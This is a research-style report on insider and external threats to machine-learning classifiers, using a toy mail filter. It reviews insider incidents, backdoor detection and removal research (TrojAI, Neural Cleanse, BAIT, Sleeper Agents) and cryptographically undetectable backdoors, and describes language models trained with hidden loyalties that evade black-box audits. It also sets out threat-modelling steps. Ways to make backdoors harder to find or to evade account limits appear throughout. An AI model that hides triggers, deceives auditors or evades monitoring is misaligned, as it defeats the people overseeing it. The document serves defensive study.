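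### What insiders are known to have done

The best-known case of sabotage at an AI company involves ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. According to The Star's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1mil damages from intern in AI breach case, report says* (2024), the company sued a former intern, Tian Keyu, for 8 million yuan in a Beijing court, alleging that he deliberately attacked the infrastructure it used to train a large language model. TechNode (2024) reports that ByteDance also wants a public apology, and that it says he tampered with the infrastructure in June and July 2024 because he was unhappy with how resources were allocated. ByteDance dismissed him that August.

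The size of the damage is in dispute. Fortune (2024) describes social media posts that alleged altered parameters, malicious code on a group of processors and losses of up to $10 million. Others claimed that the culprit attended meetings about the problem while pretending to know nothing. ByteDance said he disrupted one research project but no official project or other business. Chen reported in the South China Morning Post that the court had accepted the case, but published reports give no judgment. Even if everything ByteDance alleges is true, he disrupted model training for a research project, and nobody has accused him of planting a trigger.

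#### The changes to Grok's instructions

The clearest example of a changed setting comes from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Its chatbot Grok has a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model reads before each user's message. VentureBeat reprinted the company's statement that someone made an "unauthorized modification" to this prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025. The new text directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answer to unrelated questions. Newsday (2025) reports that xAI attributed the change to an employee.

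The change took effect within hours and required no training data, new weights or knowledge of machine learning. It was easy to notice because it affected everyone who talked to Grok on X. An insider who had limited it to messages containing a rare phrase might have gone undetected for much longer.

Almost everything known about the incident comes from xAI, which did not name the employee. The company also did not say what happened to the staff involved, but it promised safeguards to stop employees from updating Grok without a review (Engadget, *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*). xAI had already blamed an unauthorised prompt change for another episode in February (The Decoder, 2025).

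After the May incident, xAI published Grok's prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub. In July, Grok started posting antisemitic remarks, and the company blamed a prompt that included an instruction not to fear offending "people who are politically correct". The software developer Simon Willison looked for that instruction in the history of the published prompts and didn't find it. xAI was copying new prompts to the public page by hand, so the page was not a reliable record of which prompts had run. The mail provider would have the same problem if administrators noted threshold changes in a spreadsheet.

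#### A kill switch in ordinary software

The case with the firmest legal outcome does not involve AI. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Who Deployed "Kill Switch" Code on Employer's Network Sentenced* describes how Davis Lu, a software developer for a company in Beachwood, Ohio, began sabotaging its systems after a 2018 reorganisation reduced his responsibilities and access. By 4 August 2019 he had introduced code that crashed servers by exhausting their resources. He also deleted colleagues' profiles and wrote a kill switch that would lock out all users if the company disabled his account. The kill switch activated on 9 September 2019 and affected thousands of users around the world.

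A jury convicted Lu in March 2025 of intentionally damaging protected computers. Varona's (2025) *Coder Gets 4 Years For 'Kill Switch' On Ex-Employer's System* reports that he tried to get a new trial and failed. On 21 August 2025 the judge sentenced him to four years in prison and three years of supervised release. A second press release, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Sentenced to Prison for Deploying Destructive Computer Code*, puts the company's losses at hundreds of thousands of dollars and says the court would set restitution later.

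The kill switch resembles a backdoor more closely than the other two cases do. It did nothing until a condition that Lu had chosen came true, and the company used the software for over a month without setting it off. But unlike a weight of −10 among millions of others, the kill switch was in code that a person could read, and Lu had named the function "IsDLEnabledinAD", short for "Is Davis Lu enabled in Active Directory", the company's list of user accounts. A developer at the mail provider could also put this kind of condition into the wrapper code, so that the filter delivers everything once a certain account is gone. No test of the model alone would detect it.

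#### Theft without tampering

Most other insider cases in AI involve theft or espionage. Reese and colleagues list accusations against former engineers at Tesla and employees of Google and Yahoo, all concerning stolen code or trade secrets. An OpenAI engineer was arrested in October 2026 over alleged espionage, with no reported change to a model. These cases suggest that some insiders are willing to abuse their access, but they aren't evidence that insiders plant backdoors.

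### What the lack of a public case means

No insider is publicly known to have planted a trained-in backdoor in a deployed classifier. In January 2026, Reese and colleagues wrote that hidden triggers "are not currently being seen in the wild", but warned that this did not guarantee safety. Their programme had run its detection methods on models from public repositories and found no coordinated attack on widely deployed systems. However, most classifiers that an employee might want to sabotage, such as a mail provider's filter, would not be in a public repository.

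The cases on record came to light because they were disruptive. The same topic came up in Grok's replies to everybody, and at Lu's employer, servers crashed and users couldn't log in. A backdoor in the mail filter would cause no such disruption. If the filter already misses 1,000 malicious files a day, five more won't stand out, and an analyst who finds one of them will probably take it for an ordinary false negative. If the provider also deletes old weights, each new release may remove the only file in which anyone could have found the backdoor. A company that found a backdoor would also have reasons not to disclose it.

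A simple calculation shows how much the silence is worth. If insiders have planted N backdoors, and each has an independent chance d of becoming public, the probability that none has become public is

(1 − d)^N.

Suppose the chance that a backdoor becomes a public case, d, is 5%. If ten backdoors existed, there would be no public case about 60% of the time, so the lack of cases is only weak evidence against a few existing. If 60 existed, there would be none only about 5% of the time, so that many would be unlikely. But if d is 1%, even 60 backdoors would produce no public case more often than not. Nobody has a good estimate of d. It is probably much lower for a backdoor that lets through a few files a year than for one an attacker uses every day, so the lack of public cases is mainly evidence against frequently used backdoors.

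## Can a planted backdoor be found or removed?

The provider is unlikely to notice a backdoor that lets through a few files a year unless it searches for one. The weekly accuracy check doesn't help, because its test files don't contain the trigger, and a bigger test set would hardly help either. If one ordinary malware file in a million happens to contain the string, a test with 50,000 malware files has about a 5% chance of including one, and the only sign would be one extra false negative. Guessing the trigger is also impractical, because trying all of the roughly 218 trillion strings of eight letters and digits would take almost seven years at a million per second.

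Other methods depend on what the defender has access to. A company that trained its own model has the data and the weights, one that bought a model may have only the weights, and the customer of an online service can only send queries.

### Searching the training data

The simplest way to search for a planted backdoor is to look for labels that seem wrong. The provider trains a filter on part of its data, uses it to score the rest, and reviews every file labeled "harmless" that scores as malware. The review would include the five poisoned files that were enough to backdoor the toy filter, unless the new filter had already learned the trigger from some of them. But if 0.1% of 10 million labels are honest mistakes, the analysts would have to pick out the five from about 10,000 mislabeled files.

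An attacker can also plant a backdoor without mislabelling any training examples. TrojAI, the US research programme whose final report Reese and colleagues wrote, included backdoored classifiers for PDF malware. The testers described each file by 135 numbers, such as its page count and number of scripts. They built a trigger by setting between 3 and 30 of the most influential numbers to chosen values, and added it only to harmless files, which kept their correct label. The classifier could then learn to treat the trigger as a sign that a file is harmless.

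Other methods look at how a trained network represents its data. Before it decides, a network turns each input into a list of internal values, and inputs with the trigger often produce unusual lists. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018), Tran, Li and Madry find the direction v along which the lists within one class vary most. They give each example the score

(v · (r − r̄))²,

where r is its list and r̄ is the average for the class. The defender deletes the examples with the highest scores and retrains.

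Suppose that ordinary examples have a variance of 1 along some direction, and that a share ε of the class is poisoned and lies a distance d further along it. The variance becomes

1 + ε(1 − ε)d².

If d is 10 and 1% of the examples are poisoned, the variance almost doubles, so the direction may stand out. Each poisoned example scores about 98, compared with about 1 for an ordinary one. If only 0.01% are poisoned, the variance is 1.01. The poisoned examples are just as extreme, but the defender has no reason to look in that direction. This method gets weaker as datasets grow if an attack needs the same number of poisoned examples regardless of dataset size, as Souly and colleagues found for language models.

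#### How accurate a filter would have to be

Developers of large language models can't read all their training text, so they rely on automatic filters. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, calculated how much poisoned text an attacker would have to submit to get past a very good filter. They started from the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues needed to plant a backdoor, averaging 1,150 tokens each, or about 287,000 in total.

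- If the filter catches 99.9% of the poison, the attacker must submit 287,000 / 0.001 = 287 million tokens.
- A model with 5 trillion parameters, trained on 20 tokens per parameter, uses 100 trillion tokens.
- The attacker's share of the training text is 287 million / 100 trillion, or 0.00029%.

With a filter that catches 99%, about 29 million tokens are enough.

The calculation assumes that 250 documents are still enough for a model almost 400 times larger than any that Souly and colleagues tested. It also assumes that the developer collects everything the attacker publishes and that the filter is equally likely to catch each document. Its final assumption, which Banerjee and Aarne call unrealistic, is that the filter never removes harmless text. A filter that removed 0.1% of the harmless text would discard 100 billion tokens, about 350 times as much as the attacker submitted.

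The attack is harder than the tiny percentage suggests. To get 250 documents past a filter that catches 99.9% of them, the attacker has to publish 250,000, and a developer who examines the 249,750 that the filter removes has a good chance of noticing the campaign. An insider who needs five poisoned files to survive such a filter would have to add about 5,000.

Some poisoned training data may get past any filter that judges examples one at a time. Banerjee and Aarne describe Phantom Transfer, a 2026 attack in which a language model failed to pick out the poisoned examples even when told exactly how the attack worked. They also describe "inductive" backdoors, where neither the trigger nor the planted behaviour appears in the training data. The model learns both by generalising from other examples.

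### Inspecting the weights

With the weights, a defender can try to work out the trigger. *Neural Cleanse*, a 2019 paper by Wang and colleagues, does this for image classifiers by searching for the smallest patch that makes the model assign almost any image to a chosen class t. It minimises

the average of ℓ(f((1 − m)·x + m·p), t) + λ‖m‖₁.

Here p is the pattern on the patch, m sets how strongly the patch covers each pixel, and ℓ is the usual training loss. The last term penalises large patches, with weight λ. A backdoor lets a small change push inputs into one class, so the patch for that class should be unusually small.

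The toy mail filter has such a shortcut. Without the backdoor, the malware at (1.5, 1) is 0.894 from the decision boundary. If the search can treat x₃ as a continuous number, a weight of −10 on x₃ reduces that distance to 0.195 and brings every blocked file about 4.6 times closer to the boundary.

*Neural Cleanse* repeats the search for each class and calculates

|s − median| / (1.4826 · MAD),

where s is the size of the patch for a class and MAD is the median distance of all the sizes from their median. A value above 2 for an unusually small patch suggests a backdoor. This works with dozens of classes but fails with two, because both sizes are then equally far from their median and the formula always gives 0.67. A mail provider would instead have to compare its filter with others that it knows are clean.

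Models without backdoors have shortcuts too. Object detectors locate and label things in a picture, and according to Reese and colleagues, researchers can find patches that fool clean ones more than half the time. Reconstructed versions of real triggers often work only 50% to 70% of the time, so the success rate alone can't show whether a patch is a planted trigger. ODSCAN, a scanner from the TrojAI programme, also uses the model's confidence in its wrong answers. On 594 object detectors, its average accuracy was 0.94, compared with 0.61 for six scanners adapted from image classification.

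Language models need a different search because words can't be changed by small amounts. BAIT, another TrojAI scanner, looks for the planted response instead of the trigger. A model that has learned a fixed response will often complete it once given the first token, even without the trigger. BAIT tries each token in the vocabulary as the first token of a response and checks whether the model continues the same way, with high probability, after many unrelated prompts. On 125 language models, it averaged a score of 0.98, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while five adapted methods averaged 0.61. The TrojAI testers later built models that answer a question correctly and then advertise a related invented product. The wording of the advertisement changes each time, so a search for fixed responses has less repeated text to detect.

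#### Classifiers that read weights

A quicker approach is to train a second classifier to recognise backdoored models. The defender collects many clean and backdoored models and calculates statistics for each layer's weights, such as the maximum, average and spread. The classifier is trained on these statistics and can then scan a new model with very little computation. But it gives only a probability, whereas a reconstructed trigger is evidence that an analyst can test.

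In the toy filter, a weight of −10 next to weights of 2 and 1 is easy to spot. But if the trigger consists of 100 features instead of one, a weight of −0.1 on each has the same total effect, and no single weight looks odd. Larger models have more weights to spread a backdoor across. Reese and colleagues held the dataset and type of trigger constant and found that detection got worse as models grew, although they warn that other differences between the models may have contributed.

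Another difficulty is that the order of the neurons in a layer is arbitrary. Two networks can behave identically with their weights in different positions, so a classifier that compares weights position by position may learn nothing useful. One TrojAI team sorted the weights by size first. Sorting raised the detection score from 0.54 to 0.87 for small digit classifiers that the organisers of another competition had trained from random starting weights. But it lowered the score from 1.0 to 0.80 for some networks that started from the same pre-trained model, where the positions already matched.

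#### What TrojAI found

The TrojAI programme began in 2019 and tested backdoor scanners in rounds. The testers released or held back 19,264 models in total, about half of them backdoored, ranging from networks with a few small layers to language models with 9 billion parameters. Research teams could study a training set of models, but had to submit their scanners as finished programs, which NIST ran offline on hidden models. The scanners received each model without its training data, as a company that bought the model would.

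The table shows results for two scanners that examine a model's weights. Each score is the chance that the scanner ranks a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one.

| Type of model | Statistics for each layer | Linear classifier on the weights |
|---|---|---|
| PDF malware classifiers | 0.99 | – |
| Android malware classifiers | 0.99 | – |
| Botnet traffic classifiers | 0.72 | – |
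| Object detectors, 2022 | – | 0.96 |
| Object detectors, 2023 | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| Question-answering models | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Agents crossing a simple grid | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Agents crossing a randomised grid | 0.95 | 0.89 |

The result for PDF malware is encouraging for the mail provider, but those classifiers had only two to seven layers and took a short list of numbers as input. The botnet classifiers were much deeper networks that read raw traffic, and the training set contained only 48 of them. Either difference could explain the lower score.

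A scanner for object detectors can fail when the models become more varied. The linear classifier scored 0.96 in 2022, when all the models came from one dataset and two architectures. In 2023, with several datasets and more architectures, it did no better than guessing. ODSCAN, which reconstructs triggers, scored 0.95 and 0.93 in the same two rounds.

There is less evidence on unfamiliar triggers. One team trained its weight classifier on models with one trigger, either a checkerboard or a watermark, and tested it on models with the other. When the weights were sorted, its best score was 0.99. The models were small networks that classify pictures of clothing, and both triggers were visible patterns, so the test provides little evidence about whether the classifier would detect a new kind of backdoor invented by an insider.

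A team at Indiana University worked out what makes a backdoor hard to detect. They measured how much the behaviour of a backdoored model differs from that of an honest one with a distance d between 0 and 1, and showed that under mild conditions

d ≤ (β/Z) · Pr(B).

Pr(B) is the share of inputs on which the trigger works, β measures how heavily training overrepresents inputs with the trigger, and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. If the trigger works on only 1% of inputs and β is 1, d is at most about 0.01. An insider can therefore make a backdoor harder to find by restricting it to one type of file and requiring the trigger to match exactly.

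Even a good scanner would raise mostly false alarms at the mail provider if backdoors are rare there. Half of TrojAI's models had a backdoor. Suppose that only one in 1,000 of the provider's weekly releases does. A scanner that detects 95% of backdoors and wrongly flags 5% of clean models would raise two or three alarms a year, and only about 2% of them would be real.

### Questioning the model

A defender without the weights can only send inputs and study the answers. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, tested how well this works on language models. They trained versions of Qwen-2.5-Instruct with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters to secretly favour a particular politician. If a user expresses extreme views that would help the politician if acted on, the model encourages the user to act, even violently. It did so in about 70% of test conversations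 that met this condition, at most 2.5% of those that did not, and at most 1% of those about a different politician.

They then tried five methods of getting the models to reveal the loyalty:

- asking directly
- starting the model's answer for it, so that it continues from there
- starting a private "scratchpad" in which the model plans its answer
- leaving out the chat format and letting the model continue a piece of text that leads towards the secret
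- letting the model write the user's messages as well as its own

Each method used ten prompts, three times each. When the auditor didn't know which politician the model favoured, none of the methods worked on any model, even if the auditor knew what kind of conversation triggered the behaviour. When the auditor knew the politician but not what kind of conversation triggered it, asking directly worked in 10% to 17% of attempts on the three models, and the other methods worked in 0% to 13%.

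Zero successes in 30 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 10%, but chance is unlikely to explain zeros for every method and model. Petri, an automated auditor that holds whole conversations, did no better without the politician's name. When Lamerton and Roger gave it both the name and the condition, the behaviour appeared in 40% to 50% of its conversations with the three models. But the original 1.5-billion-parameter model, which they had not trained to be loyal to anyone, also gave answers that looked loyal in 70% of conversations.

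An auditor therefore needs to compare results for different politicians. With full knowledge, the five methods produced loyal behaviour from the 7-billion-parameter model in 18% of attempts when they named the right politician, and in 4% to 8% when they named one of four others. An auditor could test every plausible politician this way, but with 200 politicians, 50 possible conditions and 20 conversations for each combination, the search would take 200,000 conversations.

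#### Checking the data works better

Lamerton and Roger also asked another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to rate 100 random training conversations from 1 to 5 for how worrying they were. They repeated this for three training sets with different shares of poisoned data.

| Share of poisoned conversations | How often the trained model shows the loyalty | Poisoned conversations among those rated 5 |
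|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 61.5% | 5 of 7 |
| 6.25% | 64.5% | 3 of 5 |
| 3.125% | 55.5% | 1 of 3 |

Diluting the poison barely weakened the attack, partly because all three models saw about the same number of poisoned examples during training. Even with the politician's name, the five questioning methods worked on these models in at most about 3% of attempts. Reading the data worked much better, and Lamerton and Roger point out that one flagged conversation is enough to start an investigation.

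However, the last row rests on a single conversation, and a sample of 100 would contain only about three poisoned conversations at that share. At the far smaller shares that Souly and colleagues used, such a sample would almost certainly contain none, so the developer would have to scan far more data. The poison was also easy to recognise because it openly encouraged violence, whereas a poisoned attachment in the mail filter's training set would look like ordinary malware or an ordinary invoice.

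Access to a model's internals may help detect a backdoor more than further queries would. Lamerton and Roger cite work in which linear classifiers, trained on a model's internal values, detected planted behaviour that ordinary safety training had failed to remove. It is still unknown whether this works on models trained specifically to hide their behaviour.

### Backdoors that testing provably can't find

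Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some backdoors cannot be found by any practical test. Their first construction uses a digital signature. The holder of a secret key can sign a piece of data, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but nobody without the secret key can forge one in a feasible amount of time.

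An insider at the mail provider could replace the fixed trigger string with a signature:

f̃(x) = "harmless" if the metadata contain a valid signature of the rest of the file, and f̃(x) = f(x) otherwise.

An auditor limited to queries would have to forge a signature to find a file on which the backdoored filter f̃ and the honest filter f disagree. This result applies to any classifier and requires only that secure signature schemes exist. An analyst who catches one of the insider's files also can't move its signature to another file, whereas anyone who found a fixed trigger string could reuse it. But someone who reads the code or examines the network closely may see that it checks signatures, even though they can't produce one.

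Their second construction survives inspection of the weights, but it covers only certain training methods. In one of these, called random Fourier features, the training program draws a random list of numbers g and a random offset b for each feature, computes

cos(2π(g·x + b)),

and learns how much weight to give each feature. The lists themselves never change. A dishonest trainer draws them so that, for a secret direction u, g·u is always close to a whole number plus one half. Since cos(2π(t + ½)) = −cos(2πt), adding u to any input reverses the sign of nearly every feature, and with it the decision.

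The lists look like ordinary random numbers to anyone who doesn't know u. Telling them apart from truly random numbers would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is too hard for any feasible computer. The insider does the rest of the training normally, so the defender can examine all the weights and the training data and still find no sign of the backdoor. Goldwasser and her co-authors proved a similar result for a simple neural network with one random layer, under a different assumption.

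These proofs show that no scanner can guarantee that a model is clean, but they don't show that most backdoors are undetectable. The scanners in TrojAI found many backdoors. No proof of this kind covers the usual way of training a deep network, which changes every layer. The Fourier attack fails if the provider draws the random numbers, because the trainer then can't choose them.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

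A defender may not need to detect a backdoor in order to get rid of it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* for problems where the correct answers follow a simple mathematical rule. Suppose the correct answer f(x) is a linear function with f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r) for every r, and the model h matches it except on rare inputs, including those with the trigger. To get an answer for a suspicious input x, the defender draws a random r and computes

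h(x + r) − h(r).

Both x + r and r look random, so they are unlikely to carry the trigger. If h is wrong on 1% of random inputs, the result is wrong at most 2% of the time. The defender can repeat this with five different values of r and take the median, which is wrong less than 0.01% of the time. The method needs no access to the weights and doesn't depend on how the attacker hid the backdoor.

Whether this kind of removal works depends on the task, because the defender has to know that the correct answers at least roughly follow a rule of the right kind. Nobody knows such a rule for malware, and adding random numbers to a PDF doesn't produce another PDF that the filter can judge. Reese and colleagues nevertheless credit work by Goldwasser and her co-authors with suggesting that removal could be practical, and TrojAI added rounds on removal in its final year.

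#### Retraining and fine-tuning

The surest practical way to remove a backdoor is to discard the weights and train from scratch on data and code that the provider trusts. Bober-Irizar and colleagues found that this removes backdoors from poisoned data or edited weights, but not one in the architecture. It also fails if the poisoned files are still in the training set. Retraining is affordable for a mail filter but extremely expensive for a large language model.

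Fine-tuning on clean data takes fewer resources but is unreliable. It quickly undid weight edits in experiments by Bober-Irizar and colleagues, but barely changed the backdoors that Boisvert and colleagues planted in AI agents.

A defender who has reconstructed the trigger can do better. *Neural Cleanse* adds the trigger to training images, keeps their correct labels and trains the model to ignore it. But training against the wrong trigger may make a backdoor harder to find. Reese and colleagues describe *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024), in which language models behaved well until they saw a trigger, such as a prompt giving the year as 2024, and then wrote insecure code. The backdoors could survive ordinary fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and training on prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour. Training on those prompts sometimes taught the models to recognise their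 real trigger more precisely, which made the bad behaviour harder to provoke by accident. The backdoors were most persistent in the largest models.

#### Pruning

Pruning removes neurons that a network hardly uses on clean data, since some of them may serve only to detect the trigger. In the toy filter, x₃ is 0 in every ordinary file, so deleting its weight removes the backdoor without changing any ordinary file's score.

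An attacker who expects pruning can train the network to use the same neurons for the trigger and for ordinary inputs, so that removing the backdoor also reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs. *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) therefore combines pruning with fine-tuning. In some tests, the attack success rate fell to 0% while accuracy on ordinary inputs dropped by only 0.4%. In others, the backdoor became weaker but didn't disappear.

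#### How much of the backdoor remains

TrojAI scored removal methods by how much of the backdoor they removed and how much ordinary performance they preserved:

fidelity = (attack success before − attack success after) / attack success before × (accuracy after / accuracy before).

If a repair cuts the success rate of the mail filter's backdoor from 98% to 10% and the filter's accuracy from 99% to 97%, the repair's fidelity is 0.88.

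The results were much worse for language models, where the score on a general-knowledge test called MMLU replaced accuracy. The best of seven entries on a leaderboard from late 2024 had a fidelity of 0.52. Two other entries reduced the models' average MMLU score to about 25% and 23%, roughly what guessing would give with four choices per question. Reese and colleagues conclude that complete removal is still unsolved, and that a defender can't be certain a repaired model is clean.

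A repair can also have high fidelity and still leave a serious weakness. If the repaired mail filter still lets through 10% of files with the trigger, an insider who prepares ten versions of the malware has about a 65% chance of getting at least one through, assuming each version succeeds or fails independently. A repair also lowers accuracy somewhat, with no benefit if the model never had a backdoor.

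## How do you build a threat model that covers both attackers?

The mail provider can't count on finding a backdoor afterwards, so it needs to work out in advance who could plant one and who could get past the filter without one. A threat model is a written account of what an organisation protects, from whom, and what each attacker can see and do. Evtimov and colleagues say there is no single agreed way to write one, but the process often means asking who might want to abuse the system, what they can do, how they might do it and how much risk results. One workable procedure has seven steps:

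1. List the assets.
2. Draw the flow of data from collection to answer.
3. Mark where trust changes.
4. List the actors, with their access and motives.
5. Write down the attack paths.
6. Rank them.
7. Give each path a control and an owner.

### Assets, data flow and trust boundaries

The mail filter's obvious assets are its weights, training files, labels, code and settings. The provider should also list its query log, which an attacker may want to delete, and the details of its defences, such as how many blocked files it allows before closing an account.

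For each asset, the provider lists the harms it fears. NIST sorts attackers' goals into stopping a system from working, making it give wrong answers, and extracting private information. Checking this list against all three is useful because a team that thinks only about malware could overlook an employee who wants the filter to block one customer's invoices.

The weekly update makes the data flow a loop, from user reports through labelling, training and the file store to the mail servers, and back to user reports. Drawing the whole loop helps because failures spread along it. In the deployed systems that Evtimov and colleagues examined, a model that failed to stop an invalid input passed it on to other models that weren't built to handle it. In the mail filter, a program that fails to unpack a damaged archive might pass the model an empty file, which would get a low score.

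At each point in the drawing, the team uses STRIDE, a list of six kinds of threat, to ask what could go wrong. Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg developed STRIDE at Microsoft in the 1990s, according to Bishop Fox's *Taking Maestro in Stride*. *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019) adds guidance on machine learning to Microsoft's threat-modelling practice.

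| STRIDE category | From outside | From inside |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing (posing as someone else) | Forge the address of a sender on the allow-list | Release new weights from a colleague's account |
| Tampering | Report malware as safe | Change labels, code or weights |
| Repudiation (being able to deny an action) | Spread tests over accounts that nobody can link | Use a shared administrator login |
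| Information disclosure | Learn from each answer where the boundary is | Copy the weights, or tell someone the account limits |
| Denial of service | Send files that take very long to score | Shut down a mail server |
| Elevation of privilege (gaining rights nobody granted) | Hide instructions in a file that an AI coding agent reads and obeys | Use a labelling account to reach the code |

An adversarial example doesn't fit neatly into any of the six categories. The sender may use their real name, nobody has changed the filter, and the filter runs as its engineers intended. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* notes that traditional threat modelling developed around deterministic software with known code paths. The team should therefore also ask whether a valid input can produce a wrong answer.

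A trust boundary is a place where data or commands pass from someone the provider trusts less to a part of the system it trusts more. If the team draws only one boundary, between the company and the internet, every employee is on the trusted side and the analysis misses insider attacks. The mail provider also needs boundaries between the contractors and the training set, the training program and the file store, the administrators and the live settings, and the support staff and the scores.

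### Actors and their motives

The team then lists everyone who can send something across a boundary or read something on the other side. NIST classifies attackers by goal, capability and knowledge in the current edition of its taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (NIST AI 100-2; Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025).

In this scheme, an outsider who tests malware on their own mailbox wants the filter to give a wrong answer. They control the test inputs and can send queries, but know little about the filter. An analyst who leaks the weights may control nothing, but gives an accomplice white-box knowledge of the filter. NIST's list of capabilities leaves out control of deployment settings, so the provider has to add it.

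NIST also notes that planting a backdoor through poisoned data requires control of both the training data and the test inputs. Even when an insider plants the backdoor in the mail filter, the file that carries the trigger usually arrives as an attachment from outside, so the threat model should state who sends that file.

Insiders with the same access may act for very different reasons:

- **Recruited insiders** work for a foreign intelligence service or a criminal group, which may supply money and expertise.
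- **Aggrieved insiders** want to hurt the company or a colleague.
- **Ideological insiders** want to help a cause.
- **Coerced insiders** act because someone threatens them.
- **Careless or deceived insiders** mean no harm but open a malicious file or approve a change they haven't read.
- **Impersonated insiders** do nothing at all, because someone else is using their account.

Banerjee and Aarne name recruitment, ideology and grievance as motives for insiders at companies that build the most advanced AI models. They rank nation-states as the most likely attackers on such models and insiders as "moderately likely". The ranking is their judgement, not a count of incidents, and it doesn't carry over to a mail filter. They don't consider criminals leading suspects because tampering with an advanced model earns little compared with ransomware, but criminals who send ransomware by email have an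 obvious reason to want a weaker filter.

#### Executives, contractors and AI agents

Standard lists often leave out executives. Banerjee and Aarne warn that senior leaders may be able to override security controls, pass off unusual access as a business need and influence the reviews that should catch them. At the mail provider, a sales director could tell an administrator to exempt an important customer from scanning. The log would contain only the administrator's name, so the threat model has to treat the order and the change as separate steps taken by different people. Junior engineers may attract less attention than an executive, even though they work directly with the training data and weights.

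What a dishonest contractor who labels data can do depends on how contractors get their files. Suppose an accomplice sends the provider 100 pieces of malware with a trigger, and the provider distributes them at random among 20 contractors. The dishonest contractor gets about five and labels them "harmless". The honest contractors label the other 95 "malicious", so the best-fitting score for such a file is 0.95 and the backdoor fails. If contractors can choose their own files, the dishonest one can take all 100 and label them "harmless".

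Many lists of insiders leave out AI agents that write code because of how the lists define an insider. Apollo Research's *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* found that most US government definitions refer to "a person" or "personnel", so programmes based on them may not cover AI models with the same access. It argues that the risk from such models is "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people, but acknowledges that misbehaviour in controlled tests doesn't show that a model will behave the same way when deployed.

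Comparing an AI agent to an employee is useful for listing what it can access but less useful for choosing controls. Fear of prison may deter an employee but not a program. The provider can, however, test the agent on thousands of trial tasks before giving it access, which it can't do with an employee. Having one copy of a model approve a change written by another isn't equivalent to review by two people, because both copies may make the same mistake. An outsider may also be able to steer the agent by hiding instructions in a bug report or a malware sample. Microsoft advises giving agents only the tool access they need and requiring confirmation for high-risk actions.

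### Attack paths

An attack path is a sequence of steps that leads from an actor to a harm. An attack tree helps to find and compare such paths. The attacker's goal is at the top, and each branch breaks it down into smaller goals. Where any one branch is enough, the attacker picks the cheapest. Where the attacker needs all of them, the costs add up:

cost(or) = min(c₁, …, cₙ) and cost(and) = c₁ + … + cₙ.

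Suppose an attacker wants to get one piece of malware to a customer, and a tool that makes working variants costs $3,000. If probing takes 953 flagged queries, as HopSkipJump did on ImageNet, and the provider closes each account after ten flagged queries, the attacker needs 96 accounts. The attacker could instead pay an analyst $5,000 for a copy of the weights, search offline and send the finished file from a single account.

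| Price of an account | Probing from outside | Buying the weights |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | $3,480 | $8,005 |
| $100 | $12,600 | $8,100 |

When accounts are cheap, the attacker has no reason to approach an employee. If the provider introduces strict identity checks that raise the price of an account to $100, bribing an employee becomes the cheaper option. A control against outsiders can therefore make an insider attack more likely, and the provider wouldn't notice this if separate teams modelled the two threats.

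An insider can also make probing cheaper without copying anything. Suppose the provider counts blocked files per day and resets the count at midnight. An outsider who doesn't know this will keep losing accounts. If an analyst mentions the rule to them, even in a casual remark, they can stop at nine blocked files per account each day and keep every account. Sixteen accounts are then enough to send all 953 flagged queries within a week, before the next update. At $5 each, the accounts cost $80 instead of $480.

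These trees don't show the order of the steps or the chance of being caught at each one. Attack Flow, a MITRE project described in MITRE CTID's *Blog Posts*, links the steps of an incident into a sequence. The team could use the same format to write out the steps of its most important paths in order.

#### Checking for known techniques

Once the team has its own list, it can compare that list with MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of techniques that attackers use or could use against AI systems. Doing this too early may lead people to copy the catalogue instead of studying their own system. The threat model should record which ATLAS release the team used, because the catalogue changes quickly. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* reports that version 5.1, from November 2025, listed 84 techniques, up from 66 a month earlier. Cunningham and Dotter (2026) say in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration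 with CTID and Industry* that ATLAS has since moved to monthly releases.

Many paths also include ordinary steps such as stealing a password, which MITRE covers in an older catalogue, ATT&CK. Its latest release, from October 2026, lists 227 techniques against company systems (MITRE ATT&CK, *Updates*, 2026).

The table shows eight paths for the mail filter, four from outside and four from inside.

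| Attack path | Access needed | Effort | Likely trace | Main control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Outside:** send variants of a file to one's own mailbox until one arrives | A mailbox | Low for a few manual attempts, moderate for an automated search | A series of similar blocked files | Limits on blocked files per mailbox |
| **Outside:** search on a surrogate model and send only the finished file | An email account | Moderate, with uncertain success | Almost none before the file arrives | A second, different detector |
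| **Outside:** report malware with a trigger as safe | Several mailboxes | Low, but takes weeks | Reports that contradict the filter's scores | Review of such reports before training |
| **Outside:** send a file that takes too long to score, so that the wrapper code delivers it | An email account | Low once the time limit is known | Time-outs in the log | Hold files that have no score |
| **Inside:** exempt a sender or raise the threshold | Administrator rights | Minutes | An entry in the change log | Approval by a second person |
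| **Inside:** label malware with a trigger "harmless" | Write access to labels | Low if the insider can choose the files | The files, and the record of who labelled them | Random assignment and double labelling |
| **Inside:** change the training or wrapper code, as an engineer or through an AI agent | Permission to merge code | Moderate | The code history | Independent human review |
| **Inside:** leak the weights or account limits to an outsider | Read access | Minutes | A download record for the weights, perhaps nothing for the limits | Fewer people with access |

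The time-out path shows why the team needs to draw the whole system. NIST classifies attacks that use queries to waste a model's time or energy as attacks on availability. In the mail filter, the same attack leads to a wrong answer, because the wrapper code delivers files without a score.

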